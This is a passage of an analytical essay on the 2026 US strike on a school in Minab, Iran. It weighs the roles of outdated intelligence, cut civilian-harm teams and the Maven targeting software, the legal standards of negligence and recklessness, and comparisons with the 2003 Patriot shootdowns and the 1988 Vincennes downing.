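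Having many reviewers gave less protection than it seems to. If 36 people each had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one would notice is about 98 percent, but if all 36 relied on the same listing, it would be close to 10 percent. The investigators reportedly found that people along the whole chain were very confident the site still belonged to the Guard, which suggests that the reviews were far from independent.

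Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that specialists can compare satellite images closely for changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Without such a comparison, it argues, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. That may be too generous to the reviewers, since a single recent picture would have shown the playground and the separate entrances. But if the file contained only an old picture, even a careful reviewer would have seen a military base, however long they looked.

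Checking whether target data was out of date seems to have been feasible. If comparing a site with a current image took ten minutes, 20 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours each. These numbers are invented, and some sites would need much longer, but a headquarters with several days could have sorted its fixed targets by the date of the last check and started with those checked longest ago.

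The civilian-harm specialists would have been the most independent reviewers, and would have looked at who used the surrounding area and whether a less dangerous attack was possible. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to people involved in the inquiry, no one on that team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them. Bloomberg leaves open whether a review would have prevented the attack.

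### An old mistake in a faster system

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. A very similar error occurred without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that the databases had not recorded the embassy's move to a new address, and that an intelligence officer had questioned the target before the attack.

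The false listing of the school in Minab came from people. None of the accounts of the strike shows that a classifier mislabelled the school or that a language model invented a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Reports differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

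The opposing view concerns how the listing was later used. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it turned that intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left less opportunity to verify it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* adds that human error is hard to separate from software that shapes how people process intelligence.

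The best evidence for this view is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory information. Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was meant to perform.

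In the aircraft experiments, people followed a wrong recommendation despite evidence they could see. At Minab, staff seem instead to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the listing was sound. That inference depends on what the software can detect. Suppose 5 percent of old listings are wrong, and a program flags four in five of those and none of the correct ones. An unflagged listing then has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the program doesn't look for old data, the chance is still 5 percent.

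After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. This shows that the company thought such a check was possible, not that Maven malfunctioned in February. The tools can find a contradiction only if they have access to both conflicting records. If the 2019 note is still in a separate system, the tools cannot use it, though they might detect the playground in a recent image. The tools also give staff a better reason to rely on Maven for this check, so staff need to know how often the check fails. The military could test the tools on the February target list and count how many bad listings they find, including the school.

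The error came from people, as the human-failure view holds. The software contributed more to the failure to catch it, but was only one cause. The administration chose the pace of the assault, Hegseth cut the teams that specialised in civilian harm, and commanders did not involve the people who remained. Maven made it practical to prepare 1,000 targets within days, and some of its users wrongly thought it was also checking them. The Belgrade case suggests that a slower process without AI could have missed the school too, though the 2019 analyst's note, or one of the later warnings, might have had more time to reach a planner.

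### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Just Security's analysis, which predates CNN's report of the warnings and Bloomberg's account, argues that failing to verify the target was a breach of the law separate from attacking a civilian building. The building was fixed, American forces could observe it, and commercial satellite pictures showed that it had become a school. The analysis doubts that relying on a listing years out of date could satisfy the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

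Just Security was more cautious about war crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would generally have to prove intent and knowledge, and an officer who trusted an old database had neither. The United States is also not a party to the statute. Just Security considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because a court-martial would need to establish only that someone knew or should have known of a duty and negligently failed to perform it. This law applies only to uniformed personnel, so a targeting officer could be charged, but not a civilian analyst or a Palantir employee.

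In September the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, American forces knew of a substantial risk that they were striking a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. The mission is an investigative body, not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a trial. The mission's report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so it would be hard to argue that the mission favours Tehran.

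Whether a commander was reckless depends largely on what it means to be aware of a risk. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 old listings are wrong. A commander who knows this can be almost certain that the list contains a mistake, even though each target has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the law considers each target separately, a 1 percent risk may not seem substantial. If it considers the decision to attack the whole list without new checks, the case for finding recklessness is much stronger. CNN's report, if accurate, helps to show that senior officials knew the data were old, but it doesn't show that any of them suspected this building was a school.

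The American government rejects the mission's assessment, according to Berliner Zeitung. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In June he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. Lawfare reports that officials including Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school or civilians. These denials cover intent, but not recklessness or a failure to verify the target.

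The mission also attributed to the United States an attack the same month on a sports centre in Lamerd, which it said killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command said in March that its forces had not launched any strikes into the city that day. Without agreement on who attacked, investigators are unlikely to learn how anyone reviewed the target.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Older accidents with air-defence systems are better documented, because governments published their investigations. They include errors in opposite directions.

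On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world instead of only the ones Iraq might have used. The Tornado sent no reply to the battery's identification signal, probably because of an equipment fault.

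The crew had about a minute to decide. They had the authority to hold fire, but their training had focused more on recognising threats than false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew did not have the wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their approval therefore failed the working test on information and time, and arguably on competence.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down the American F-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very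 rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, and crews needed to be more skeptical of the system than their training had taught them to be.

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had made a different mistake. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. He fired about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board.

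The U.S. Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes* accident blamed stress and found that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The ship's Aegis system supplied correct numbers, but people misread or misreported them, and the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. Aegis had not labelled the aircraft an airliner or advised the captain to hold fire. Writers often present the accident as a case of people rejecting a machine that was right. That is roughly fair, but it is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than a case in which an officer refuses a clear and correct recommendation.

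| Case | What the system supplied | What people believed | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | A wrong classification | The classification | The wider air picture, and training on false alarms |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct altitude and code | Colleagues' wrong reports | A second reading of the altitude |
| Minab, 2026 | A site from an old listing, apparently with no warning | That the listing was current | A recent image, or the 2019 note |

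A general order to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner, which an order to trust them more might have saved. Neither order would have helped much at Minab, where staff needed to know which checks Maven performed before they could decide how far to trust it.

The *Vincennes* crew had the least excuse for their mistake, since they already had the evidence on board. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby American frigate, was tracking the same aircraft and had concluded that it was no threat.
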